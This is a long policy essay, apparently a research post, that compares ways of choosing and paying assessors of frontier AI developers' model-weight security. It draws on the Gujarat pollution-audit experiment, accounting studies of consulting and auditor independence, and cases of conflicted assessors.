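Several American schemes would give private assessors an official role but let developers choose among them. The government would set safety outcomes and license "independent verification organisations", which would compete to certify developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that reached the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain one. Connecticut has already passed a law creating a pilot programme with up to five of these organisations. Supporters say that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators do, and that competition will keep their standards high.

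*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an Institute for Law and AI essay in AI Frontiers, argues that competition among verifiers weakens scrutiny when the developer is the customer. A developer has a reason to prefer whichever verifier is easiest to satisfy, and the verifiers know it. The essay compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks and other issuers shopped around for an agency that would approve their securities, which put pressure on all the agencies to be lenient.

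There is some evidence that who pays for credit ratings affects them. The economists Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by companies and the other by investors, gave the same companies. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

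Some assessors would keep the present arrangement and add a supervisor. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN concedes that a "pay-for-play business" will always look less than impartial, and says accreditors should watch the assessors. Fathom is the nonprofit behind model legislation for verification organisations, so it has a stake in this answer. An accreditor can punish a firm for being lenient only if it learns that a certificate was wrong, and the theft of model weights may never come to light.

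### The Gujarat experiment

The best direct test of changing who chooses and pays the auditor comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. The scheme already had safeguards. An audit firm could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, its teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, when proper measurements at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

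Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for two years, 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized factories that were eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them into a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
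- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditor's readings, chosen at random. Half of these back-checks took place within 10 days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

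The back-checks showed that the old system was badly corrupt. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second), and they reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the new system.

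Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions averaged 0.21 standard deviations below those of factories in the old system. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories in the old system account for some of the overall difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped.

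The dirtiest factories made nearly all the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished factories. It threatened closure or ordered a power cut over 70% of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a factory was slightly over. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. An honest report on a developer's weight security would probably also need a penalty behind it to change the developer's behaviour.

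Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, central payment, the flat fee and the back-checks only as a package, because they had too few factories to try each one separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether paying auditors from a pool would work without the back-checks. The researchers doubt that it would, since an auditor could keep the higher fee, or pass some of it back to the factory, and go on inventing readings. The accuracy bonus started a year later, so its effect can be partly separated from the rest. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, which suggests that it helped. But all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time, so other changes that year could explain some of the jump.

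The results apply only partly to the security of model weights. In Gujarat, a college could sample the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar number. If a second team also fails to reach a developer's weights, both teams may have missed the same route. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to choose from, and far fewer firms could test a developer against a state-level attacker. Duflo and her colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, which would make sense for AI developers. Still, Gujarat had rotation and harsh penalties on paper before the experiment, and neither had kept auditors honest while factories hired them.

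### Proposals for AI assessors

The Institute for Law and AI would require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that approves weak defences may have to pay for the damage itself. Insurers can also have better reasons to invest in safety than their customers do. The institute gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbouring houses. Homeowners tend to spend too little on fire safety because they ignore this benefit to others, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gains from every improvement.

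Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes compulsory liability insurance backed by two more layers. An industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would back the insurance for the most extreme losses.

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose in Tech Policy Press that developers pay into a common fund. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 they estimated this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors, pay them and move them between developers after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

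The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes giving government more of the work. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers, funded by fees that companies opt into. Voluntary funding is a weakness, because a developer that can stop contributing after a harsh report still has some power over its assessors, even if it can only cut funding for all of them at once. The Tech Policy Press fund seems to share this weakness, since the proposal does not include a law to compel payment. The PCAOB avoids the problem because the levy that funds it is compulsory.

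In an appendix on the risks of "auditee pays" models, Brundage and colleagues discuss alternatives including payment by insurers, pools run by regulators, industry levies, and payment by businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because both have more reason than a developer to want an accurate assessment. But they decline to recommend any one model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

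Two of the paper's many authors have a commercial interest in insurance because they work for an AI insurer, the AI Underwriting Company. Fortune (2026) lists the company among the funders of Brundage's institute. Payment by donors also has problems. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces how both former employees of developers and money from the effective altruism movement recur across the nonprofits that evaluate AI.

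### Four designs for weight security

A false pass is a certificate that the weights are safe from a given attacker when they aren't. Ideally, whoever chooses the assessor would lose heavily from a false pass and be able to recognise a poor test. None of the four main designs fully meets both conditions.

| Who chooses the assessor | Who bears the cost of a false pass | What happens if the payer cannot judge the work |
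|---|---|---|
| A regulator, with the developer paying a fixed fee | Mostly the public and the developer | Careless and careful assessors earn the same |
| A levy-funded pool | Mostly the public and the developer | The pool may favour cheap or famous firms |
| An insurer | The insurer, but only for losses that its policy covers | The insurer may raise its price or refuse cover instead of improving the test |
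| A government, which uses its own team | Mostly the public, including through damage to national security | Ministers and lawmakers may mistake an undetected theft for good security |

Assignment by a regulator stops a developer from shopping for a lenient assessor, and a fixed fee stops it from rewarding a favorable report. But the official who picks the assessor loses little if a foreign intelligence service later copies the weights. The assessor may not lose much either, since Fathom describes liability for a wrong pass as almost entirely unresolved. A fixed fee also gives the assessor a reason to do less work. If the regulator can't tell a good test from a bad one, the assessor can spend two weeks on a job that needs twelve and keep the money it saves.

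A levy-funded pool faces the same difficulty, and it also makes the assessor dependent on the pool instead of the developer. The firm with the $3 million client would no longer need to please that developer, but if it did all its work for the pool, 100% of its revenue would come from there. That is fairly harmless if the pool's managers want accurate reports, but much worse if developers control its board, which could then discourage harsh reports about any of them.

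Regulators and pools could borrow an idea from the economist Rahman, which Duflo and her colleagues mention as an alternative to back-checks. The payer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For weight security, a regulator could plant a forgotten account that leads to a decoy file. If the assessor missed it, the regulator could demand an explanation without having to understand the rest of the report. Planted flaws would be better at exposing lazy assessors than unimaginative ones, because an assessor could find every planted flaw and still miss a route that only an intelligence service would think of. Someone at the developer would also have to know about the account and keep it secret.

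In principle, insurers have the strongest incentive to assess carefully. The inspection body TÜV grew out of an association that German businessmen founded after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association both inspected and insured boilers, so it could expect a claim if it passed a bad one. But a boiler explosion is obvious, while a government could copy a model's weights quietly. The insurer may then owe nothing for years, because liability insurance would pay only if someone used the copy to cause harm, the victims traced the harm to the theft and made a claim, and a court held the developer responsible. Insurers also often exclude acts of war and some state-backed cyberattacks, so a policy could fail to cover attacks by the groups that matter most here.

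Insurers may not be able to judge assessors' work any better than regulators can. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers cannot see whether the controls a customer claims to have actually exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed checks that would let insurers reduce risk instead of only pricing it. An insurer of frontier developers would also have only a handful of customers and perhaps no known thefts to learn from, whereas a fire insurer can learn from thousands of fires.

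Developers would presumably also still choose their insurer, and could pick one that asks few questions. In an ordinary market, such an insurer would eventually go broke paying claims, but that threat is weak if claims are almost never made. Stetler's proposed federal backing for extreme losses might be necessary to persuade anyone to offer cover, but it would shift the worst losses from a false pass to taxpayers, which weakens the main argument for using insurers.

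A government team is best suited to test defences against state-level attackers. A government is harmed if a rival state steals the weights, and its intelligence agencies may know how that rival breaks into networks. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI through 2029. The current bill gives CAISI no new charter, but the Foundation for American Innovation still wants Congress to support the center.

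The individual officials, however, wouldn't pay for a theft out of their own budgets, and they might face pressure to pass a company the government favours or fail one it dislikes. The Federation of American Scientists thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent, which is one reason it prefers private auditors under federal oversight. An intelligence agency might also want to keep quiet about a flaw it uses against other countries. And if the team weren't very good, few outsiders would be able to notice.

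For weight security, a government team or a regulator with a compulsory levy looks more promising than insurance. Both need somebody competent to repeat or spot-check the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Insurance may work better for frequent, visible harms, such as AI products giving customers bad advice.

### Combining these designs with a ban

Supporters of a ban can reply that they don't have to choose between it and changing who chooses and pays the assessor. Brundage and colleagues include mixtures of funding models among their options, and a government could adopt any of the four designs and also restrict what assessors sell.

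Developers could easily get around a pool without such a restriction. Suppose the pool pays a firm $1 million to test a developer it is assigned. If the developer may still offer that firm a $10 million repair contract next year, the firm has much the same reason to be lenient as before. Duflo and her colleagues worried that factories could undermine a fixed fee with side payments to the auditor. In AI security, a consulting contract would be a legal way to make such a payment. Random assignment could also send a firm to test storage it had designed, unless the regulator first checked for past work.

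These designs would in turn make a ban more effective, because a developer cannot exploit an assessor's wish to be rehired if someone else chooses next year's assessor.

A client-specific ban could probably be introduced sooner than a pool. Illinois could add the ban to its Act in a few sentences, whereas a pool needs a levy, managers and a list of qualified assessors. The FRONTIER Act offers another route. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the rules for licensing and overseeing verification organisations, and the bill sets a 180-day deadline for that work. Those rules might be able to restrict what a verifier sells to the developers it assesses. Taking the choice of verifier away from developers would be a larger change, and Congress would probably have to write it into the bill.

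## Whether selling other services makes assessors more lenient

The case for a ban assumes that assessors go easier on a client that also buys other services from them. Too few firms assess the security of model weights for researchers to test this on them yet. Researchers have tested it on financial auditors for two decades, because American listed companies have had to publish what they pay their auditors since 2001. Most of the studies find no clear link between fees for other services and bad auditing. The evidence from security is thinner and consists mainly of a few cases in which a firm had an obvious conflict of interest.

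### Profits that just reach the forecast

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) used the first fee disclosures, which 3,074 non-financial companies filed between February and June 2001, in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*. More than 95% of these companies bought other services from their auditor, and those services made up about half of the average company's bill, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*.

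One of their measures was how often a company's profits only just reached stock market analysts' forecasts. A company that is one cent per share short can often make up the difference, for example by recording a sale a little early, and a lenient auditor will allow it. Companies that bought a lot of other services from their auditors landed just above the forecast more often than companies that bought few, which would not be expected if those services made no difference. A typical company would be 8% more likely to meet the forecast or beat it by a cent if it moved from the bottom quarter to the top quarter, ranked by the share of its auditor's fees that came from other services.

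Frankel and colleagues also looked at accruals, the part of profit that has not arrived as cash, such as a sale that the customer hasn't paid for yet. They estimated normal accruals from each industry's average and treated the rest as the managers' choice. Companies that bought more services had larger unexplained accruals. But buying more services was not linked to reporting profits slightly higher than the year before. Nelson thinks this is because investors at the time cared more about forecasts. That may be right, but it is easy to think of such an explanation after the fact.

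Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, disputed these findings. Companies that are growing fast or doing badly tend to have unusual accruals even without manipulation, and they may also need more consultants. When Ashbaugh and colleagues adjusted accruals for performance, their results differed from Frankel's, and they found no significant link between fees and meeting forecasts.

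The two teams also measured fees differently. As *The PCAOB's 2006 Tax Service Restrictions and Earnings Management* (2025) points out, Frankel and colleagues relied partly on the share of fees that came from other services, while Ashbaugh and colleagues used the dollar amount of those fees. Suppose one company pays its auditor $1 million for the audit and $1 million for consulting, and another pays $6 million for the audit and $4 million for consulting. The first company's consulting share is higher (50% against 40%), but the second company's auditor has four times as much consulting income to lose.

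Ashbaugh and colleagues still found larger unexplained accruals at companies that bought more services, according to *The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023), a review of 124 published studies. But Ashbaugh's team did not find more of the accruals that raise profits, which are the ones a lenient auditor would usually let through.

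### Bankruptcy warnings and corrected accounts

Accruals depend on managers as much as on auditors, but the auditor alone decides whether to issue a going-concern opinion, a warning that a client may soon go out of business. Managers dread these warnings because lenders may then refuse them money, so they are a good test of whether an auditor will deliver bad news. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between these warnings and either fees for other services or audit fees. They suggest that auditors feared lawsuits and a damaged reputation more than they valued the extra business. This is quite believable for going-concern opinions, because the auditor's mistake is obvious if a company collapses a few months after its auditor raised no doubts.

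Later researchers mostly agree with them. Quick and colleagues list 19 studies of going-concern opinions. Ten found no link between these opinions and fees for other services, four found fewer warnings where those fees were higher, and the results of the other five depended on details such as the type of service or client.

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, studied restatements (corrections to published accounts) from 1995 to 2000. Their sample included 382 companies that had restated their accounts and 443 similar companies that had not, according to a press report, *Study: Tax Work Doesn't Compromise Auditor Objectivity*. They also had detailed fee data, so they could distinguish between kinds of service.

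Kinney and colleagues found no significant link between restatements and two services that Congress banned in 2002, internal audit and the design of financial information systems. Companies that restated had tended to buy more of a mixed group of "unspecified" services, and less tax work. The lack of a link for systems design weakens the case for applying the accountants' list of banned services to AI, because designing financial systems is the service on the list most like designing the storage for model weights. However, a study like this can easily miss a real effect if few companies in the sample bought the service.

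### Business that auditors hope to win

An auditor can also be tempted by work it doesn't have yet. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future nonaudit service fees and audit quality*, picked out clients that bought few nonaudit services from their auditor in one year and many more in the next. Services provided next year can't teach the auditor anything that would improve this year's audit, so if this year's audit is worse, the likely reason is the prospect of those fees.

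Before Sarbanes-Oxley, these clients' accounts showed more signs of manipulation. Their accruals looked worse even after adjustment for performance, and they more often classified ordinary costs as "special items", which makes the core business look more profitable. The effect was particularly strong at companies with powerful reasons to manipulate their profits. According to Quick and colleagues' summary, it disappeared after the Act.

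The study's main limitation is that the researchers could see what clients bought later but not what auditors had expected them to buy. A company in trouble might have both manipulated its accounts and needed more consultants the following year. Still, this is probably the best accounting evidence for banning advisory work and remediation, and it suggests the ban should continue for some time after the assessment, as it does under the EU's Digital Services Act. Causholli and colleagues also think regulators should look at how firms pay their partners, because partners at the time were under pressure to sell more services.

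Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer (2021), in *The distraction effect of non-audit services on audit quality*, studied the local offices of audit firms from 2005 to 2015, using 29,502 observations. Where an office put more emphasis on other services, more of its clients restated their accounts, including clients that bought almost none of those services. The effect appeared once other services made up about a quarter of what the office earned from its audit clients, according to Roddel (2020), in *Quality suffers for audit offices that emphasize non-audit services, study shows*. Fee dependence can't easily explain why a client that buys almost nothing extra gets a worse audit. Beardsley and colleagues think the emphasis on other services distracts the office from its audits.

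Their measure leaves out consulting for companies the firm doesn't audit, which a client-specific ban would still allow. Maksymov's *The Revival of Large Consulting Practices at the Big 4* describes a study that comes closer to measuring this. The four biggest accounting firms bought 63 consulting businesses between 2007 and 2015 and sold most of their consulting to companies they did not audit. Severe misstatements became more likely among clients of the nearby audit office when the new business had nothing to do with auditing, and less likely when it had relevant skills, such as data analysis. Security consulting is much closer to security assessment than most consulting is to auditing, so on this evidence, advising other developers might improve an assessor's work.

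### Why the studies disagree

Companies chose which services to buy with these fees, whereas Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors to factories in Gujarat at random. A company's reasons for buying a service may also affect its accounts. A company with disorganized records may hire its auditor to help sort them out and then have to restate its accounts, even if the auditor is honest. A careful company may buy a lot of tax advice and also make few mistakes, which would make tax advice look more useful than it is.

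Researchers also can't observe audit quality directly, so they rely on indirect measures. Some companies really do beat their forecasts by a cent without manipulating their earnings. A missing going-concern opinion is a failure only if the client needed one, and studies often ignore false alarms. Restatements are probably the best public measure, but they are rare and include only errors that somebody found.

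Reports of serious weaknesses in a company's internal controls are accounting's closest equivalent to the findings of a security assessment. Quick and colleagues cite several studies in which companies that paid their auditor more for other services had fewer reported weaknesses. Leniency could easily explain this, but De Simone and colleagues, who looked at tax services, concluded that these companies had improved their controls in good time. If an assessor found few flaws in storage that it had repaired itself, a developer's insurer would likewise have to work out whether the repair had worked or the assessor hadn't looked very hard.

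Lacking a direct measure of audit quality, Bell, Causholli and Knechel (2015) used one big firm's internal ratings of its own audits in *Audit Firm Tenure, Non-Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality*. They found no overall link between fees for other services and audit quality, but higher fees went with better audits among clients registered with the SEC and worse ones among private clients. One possible reason is that auditors of listed companies have to worry about inspectors, shareholders' lawsuits and short sellers. Assessors of weight security have less to fear from these, so the private clients may be the better comparison.

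### What the bans seem to have changed

Most of this research compares companies that paid different fees, which doesn't directly test the effect of a ban. *The PCAOB's 2006 Tax Service Restrictions and Earnings Management* tests the PCAOB's rules on tax services and on fees that depend on results. It uses 20,043 yearly records from 2002 to 2009 to compare companies that the rules probably affected with companies that they probably didn't, before and after the change. It finds no detectable effect on any of four measures of manipulated profits. Earlier researchers had also found no effect on restatements or going-concern opinions. But these rules were a narrow addition to a list that already barred the most obvious conflicts, so their apparent lack of effect doesn't mean that the original list was ineffective.

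The evidence on the original list is more favourable but harder to interpret. *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality* (Biswas, Griffin and Lont) found that around 2002 auditors with higher fees for other services gave fewer going-concern warnings. Restatements were also higher at that time, and both measures later moved in a way that suggests better audits. But besides banning services, Sarbanes-Oxley brought in inspections and gave audit committees control over hiring auditors, and Andersen's collapse must have frightened other firms.

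Quick and colleagues conclude that concern about actual audit quality does not justify restricting other services. The link between other services and worse audits may be even weaker than it appears in published studies, because studies that find no link are harder to publish. Most British studies, however, do find worse audits where fees for other services are higher.

The reviewers would still keep a list of barred services, because investors tend to trust an audit less when the auditor sells a lot of other work. This argument is reasonable when accounts are mostly accurate and the problem is that investors trust them too little. It is weaker for a certificate that a developer's model weights are secure, because nobody knows how accurate such certificates are, and a ban that made insurers trust them more without making them more accurate would do harm.

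### What auditors learn from other work

Supporters of safeguards say that assessors learn things from advisory work that help them in later assessments, and accounting research offers some evidence for this. Kinney and colleagues' result on tax is consistent with it. In a 2008 study, Robinson found that among companies that went bankrupt, those that had bought more tax services from their auditor were more likely to have received a going-concern warning beforehand. Preparing a company's tax returns may help an auditor notice that it is running out of money.

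Banks are another example. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act made large banks test how they would cope with another shock, and some hired their auditors to help. *Regulatory consulting and banks' financial reporting quality* reports that these banks then made more accurate provisions for bad loans. The improvement was larger in the fourth quarter than in the others, which suggests that knowledge from the consulting reached the auditors, who do much of their work on the year-end accounts.

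Unlike the design of weight storage, tax advice and stress tests can teach an auditor about the client without giving it much of its own work to check. The closest counterexample is a study by Prawitt and colleagues, in which companies that gave internal audit work, one of the services Congress banned, to their outside auditor were at lower risk of misleading accounts.

Pandey, Shen and colleagues surveyed about 80 audit partners at the four biggest firms for *Independence at What Cost?* (2026). The share who frequently worked with their firm's consultants fell from 62% before Sarbanes-Oxley to 23% afterwards. A large majority said this contact used to improve their understanding of clients' businesses, and few thought the restrictions had improved audits. But the partners were recalling work from more than twenty years ago, and the Act had cost their firms a lot of business. Partners and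 directors interviewed for the study that Maksymov describes were less enthusiastic about working with consultants, who they said usually had little reason to help the auditors.

### Experiments on judging one's own work

Studies of fees can't reveal much about the self-review threat, because the size of a fee doesn't show whether the auditor later checked its own work. Gramling, Schneider and Bhaskar (2018) tested for this threat in *Do Consulting Services Performed by Internal Auditors Influence Their Subsequent Assessments*, an experiment on companies' own internal auditors. Each judged how serious a flaw in a company's controls was. Auditors whose role included earlier consulting were less likely to call the flaw a "material weakness", the most serious category, but only if the flaw was in something they had advised on.

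This study is the closest to the concern about a firm that designs the storage for model weights and then tests it. Internal auditors have no consulting contract to lose, so fee dependence probably doesn't explain the result. However, the samples were fairly small, and a rather high number of participants failed the questions checking whether they had understood the set-up. The result supports banning firms from assessing their own designs more strongly than it supports banning all advisory work.

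*The Impact of Consulting Services on Audit Quality* (Kowaleski, Mayhew and Tegeler, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants played auditors and managers in small markets. Some auditors sold no consulting, some sold it to the clients they audited, and some sold it only to others. Audit quality did not differ on average, but it varied more when auditors also sold consulting. An analysis that was not planned in advance found a likely reason, which is that consulting made auditors more cooperative, so audits got better when managers wanted good ones and worse when managers wanted bad ones.

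If assessors behave in the same way, a developer whose security chief wants to find the flaws would benefit from hiring its own adviser to look for them. A developer that mainly wants a clean certificate before it raises money would get a more lenient assessment. An insurer that sees only the certificate can't tell the two developers apart. This difference between clients may also help explain why so many studies find no average effect.

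### The guards who supplied the attackers

A dispute over American nuclear power plants is probably the closest case to the security of AI model weights, because it involved staged attacks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests a plant's guards by sending a mock terrorist team against them. In 2004 the industry's lobby group hired Wackenhut, a security company, to supply and manage the attackers. Wackenhut also guarded 30 of the country's 64 nuclear power sites, according to POGO, a watchdog group that called the choice a "blatant conflict of interest". Wackenhut could protect its own contracts by going easy on the plants it guarded, and it might win new ones by attacking harder at plants guarded by competitors.

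The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered the conflict and allowed the arrangement with safeguards. The manager of the attackers would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive. According to a letter from the NRC, the team would include guards from plants that Wackenhut's competitors protected, and nobody would take part in an attack on their home plant. These rules were sensible for individuals, but the chief executive was also responsible for the guarding contracts. The NRC's own evaluation of each exercise was probably a better safeguard than any of Wackenhut's promises.

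The NRC Office of the Inspector General opened a special inquiry into how the Commission had handled the choice. The Center for Effective Government's *Gaps Remain in Nuclear Facility Security* reports that Government Accountability Office staff separately watched three exercises and found problems. In one exercise, the guards may have learned what was coming because the attack plan was poorly protected, a lapse that could happen no matter who employs the attackers.

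There is firmer evidence of an unfair test at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee where Wackenhut ran the guard force. In January 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that two of the guards had seen computer simulations of the planned attacks shortly before an exercise the previous summer, which made the results unreliable. But Wackenhut was supplying the defenders there, so the report doesn't prove that its mock attackers later went easy on colleagues at power plants, and there seems to be no public evidence that they did. Comparing results at plants that Wackenhut guarded with results at the others would help check this, but the NRC keeps detailed results secret for security reasons. A developer would want to keep the results of tests on its weight storage secret for the same reasons.

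### The consultants who changed their reports

New York's financial regulator has published better evidence that assessors will soften a report for a client. Between 2013 and 2015, it penalised three consultancies over their reviews of banks' compliance with rules on sanctions and money laundering. The banks chose and paid the consultants, and officials relied on the reports.

| Consultant | Bank | What the regulator objected to | Settlement |
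|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's financial advisory business (2013) | Standard Chartered | It dropped a recommendation about payment messages after the bank objected, and gave the bank other clients' confidential information | $10 million, and a year without new work of this kind in New York |
| PwC's regulatory advisory business (2014) | Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ | At the bank's request, it removed a warning about instructions to strip revealing details from payments | $25 million, and two years |
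| Promontory (2015) | Standard Chartered | It softened or left out wording that might have hurt the bank | $15 million, and six months |

All three cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the evidence. The regulator said it had found no sign that Deloitte intentionally helped Standard Chartered launder money. Promontory first rejected the accusations, then admitted only that some of its work had not met the regulator's current requirements.

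In all three settlements, the pressure on the consultant came from the client paying for the report, not from a second contract that the consultant was trying to protect. A ban on selling other services would have left that pressure in place. These cases therefore support changing who chooses and pays the assessor at least as much as they support a ban. They also depended on a regulator with unusual powers, which could demand drafts and internal emails and see what the consultants had taken out.

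### The accusations against Delve

A recent dispute over security certificates is much less settled. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 examinations and similar checks. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused it of inventing evidence for customers and of preparing auditors' conclusions before the auditors had reviewed anything. Delve denied misleading its customers and said that independent auditors issue the final reports. An anonymous accusation carries less weight than a finding by a court or regulator and is not proof. If the accusation were true, many companies would have relied on worthless reports without noticing, because a bad report looks much like a good one until a breach occurs.

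### When nobody notices the theft

DeFond and colleagues' explanation for honest auditing depends on the risk of exposure, which is much lower for an assessor of weight security.

State-level attackers can stay hidden for a long time even from good defenders, and some of their operations may never be discovered. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates to widely used software from SolarWinds, and used it to enter American government departments and large companies. The updates began to go out in March, but the public learned of them only in December, after the security company FireEye found intruders in its own network.

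Suppose, as before, that a harsh report would cost a firm that sells only certificates $200,000 in expected fees, and would cost a firm that also hopes for repair work $2.2 million. Suppose too that ignoring a serious flaw has a 20% chance of leading to a theft, and that a firm would lose $50 million in business and lawsuits if people learned that it had passed the bad defences. The expected cost of keeping quiet then depends on how many thefts come to light:

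- If half do, it is $5 million, and neither firm has a financial reason to ignore the flaw.
- If 4% do, it is $400,000. The firm that sells only certificates should still report the flaw, but the firm that hopes for repair work does better by keeping quiet.
- If 1% do, it is $100,000, and both firms do better by keeping quiet.

These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A ban matters most where a moderate share of failures come to light. It makes little difference where most do, and it isn't enough where almost none do. In auditing, enough failures may come to light to keep most firms honest, with or without consulting contracts. If so, the weak link that accounting researchers find between consulting and lenient audits is poor evidence that the link would be weak in AI security. This argument is only about financial incentives, and many assessors would report the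 flaw anyway because they take pride in their work.

Pride helps less when assessors review their own designs. An assessor who believes in a bad design normally learns of the flaw when the design fails. But if a thief leaves no trace, the assessor may go on recommending the design to other developers for years.

Researchers would also struggle to learn whether assessors of weight security are lenient, because they would have no equivalent of restatements to count. Somebody would have to check the assessments directly. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for independent studies of audit quality and publish the results. They also want a body modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. For weight security, such a body could send a second team to repeat some of the tests and compare assessors that sell repairs with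 assessors that don't. But Frankel and colleagues needed more than 3,000 companies to find a difference of 8%. With only a handful of frontier developers, each assessed once a year, nobody could expect to detect a difference of that size for decades.

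## Whether enough qualified assessors would remain under a ban

A ban can work only if each developer can still find a good assessor among the firms that remain eligible. Opponents can argue that very few people know how to imitate a leading intelligence service, so disqualifying any of them would leave developers with weaker assessors or none. This argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have published a count of the firms that can do this work, and most of the evidence is about other kinds of assessment.

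### What is known about supply

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the nonprofits and government institutes that specialise in frontier AI safety evaluations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on them. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 people and Apollo at 15 to 20. These figures are rough and nearly a year old, and most of the people counted test how models behave, which takes different skills from breaking into networks.

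Brundage and colleagues describe a large, mature security industry that sells penetration tests, SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, and some leading developers already use it. But they say that assessment of the protections specific to AI, including those for model weights, is far less developed. They also warn that imitating a stronger attacker is harder and more expensive, and that a real state-level attacker may succeed where a realistic imitation failed. A firm that can assess a bank well may therefore not be capable enough to assess a frontier developer.

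Some of the paper's authors work for assessors that would benefit if funders decided the field needed more money. But the shortage makes the authors' own proposal for widespread audits harder to carry out.

NetChoice (2026), a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, went further in opposing the Illinois Act. It told legislators in May that auditing the safety of frontier models had no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. It asked them to remove the audit requirement, or at least delay it until an independent study had been done and all three existed. Some of its members would have to pay for these audits, so it had an obvious interest in describing them as impossible. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), a column republished by CPA Practice Advisor, likewise says that the Act "describes a profession that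 does not exist".

NetChoice is right that nobody certifies assessors for this work, but its objection applies to the audit itself, with or without a ban. If no firm is qualified, a ban has no qualified firms to exclude. The shortage is an argument against a ban only if a few qualified firms exist and most of them also sell advice or repairs.

NetChoice also understates the supply of assessors. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, already sells accredited AI assurance, according to an article by its chief executive, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. But Desai has the opposite interest to NetChoice, since Schellman would like more of this work. Accreditation for AI assurance also doesn't show that a firm can anticipate how a foreign intelligence service would attack.

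The most persuasive warning comes from advocates of independent verification organisations, who are alarmed about staffing, as Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*. Too few people have the right skills for a strong system, such as one proposed in Massachusetts that would give these organisations early access to models and the power to question developers. Training more people may take longer than many realise.

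AI developers' ownership of security firms further reduces the supply of assessors. Mandiant, one of the best-known firms for investigating state hackers, has belonged to Google since 2022. It could not credibly assess Google, and OpenAI might not want a rival's subsidiary studying how it stores its model weights. A ban on consulting would not cause either problem, but it would apply to a pool of assessors that such ties had already reduced.

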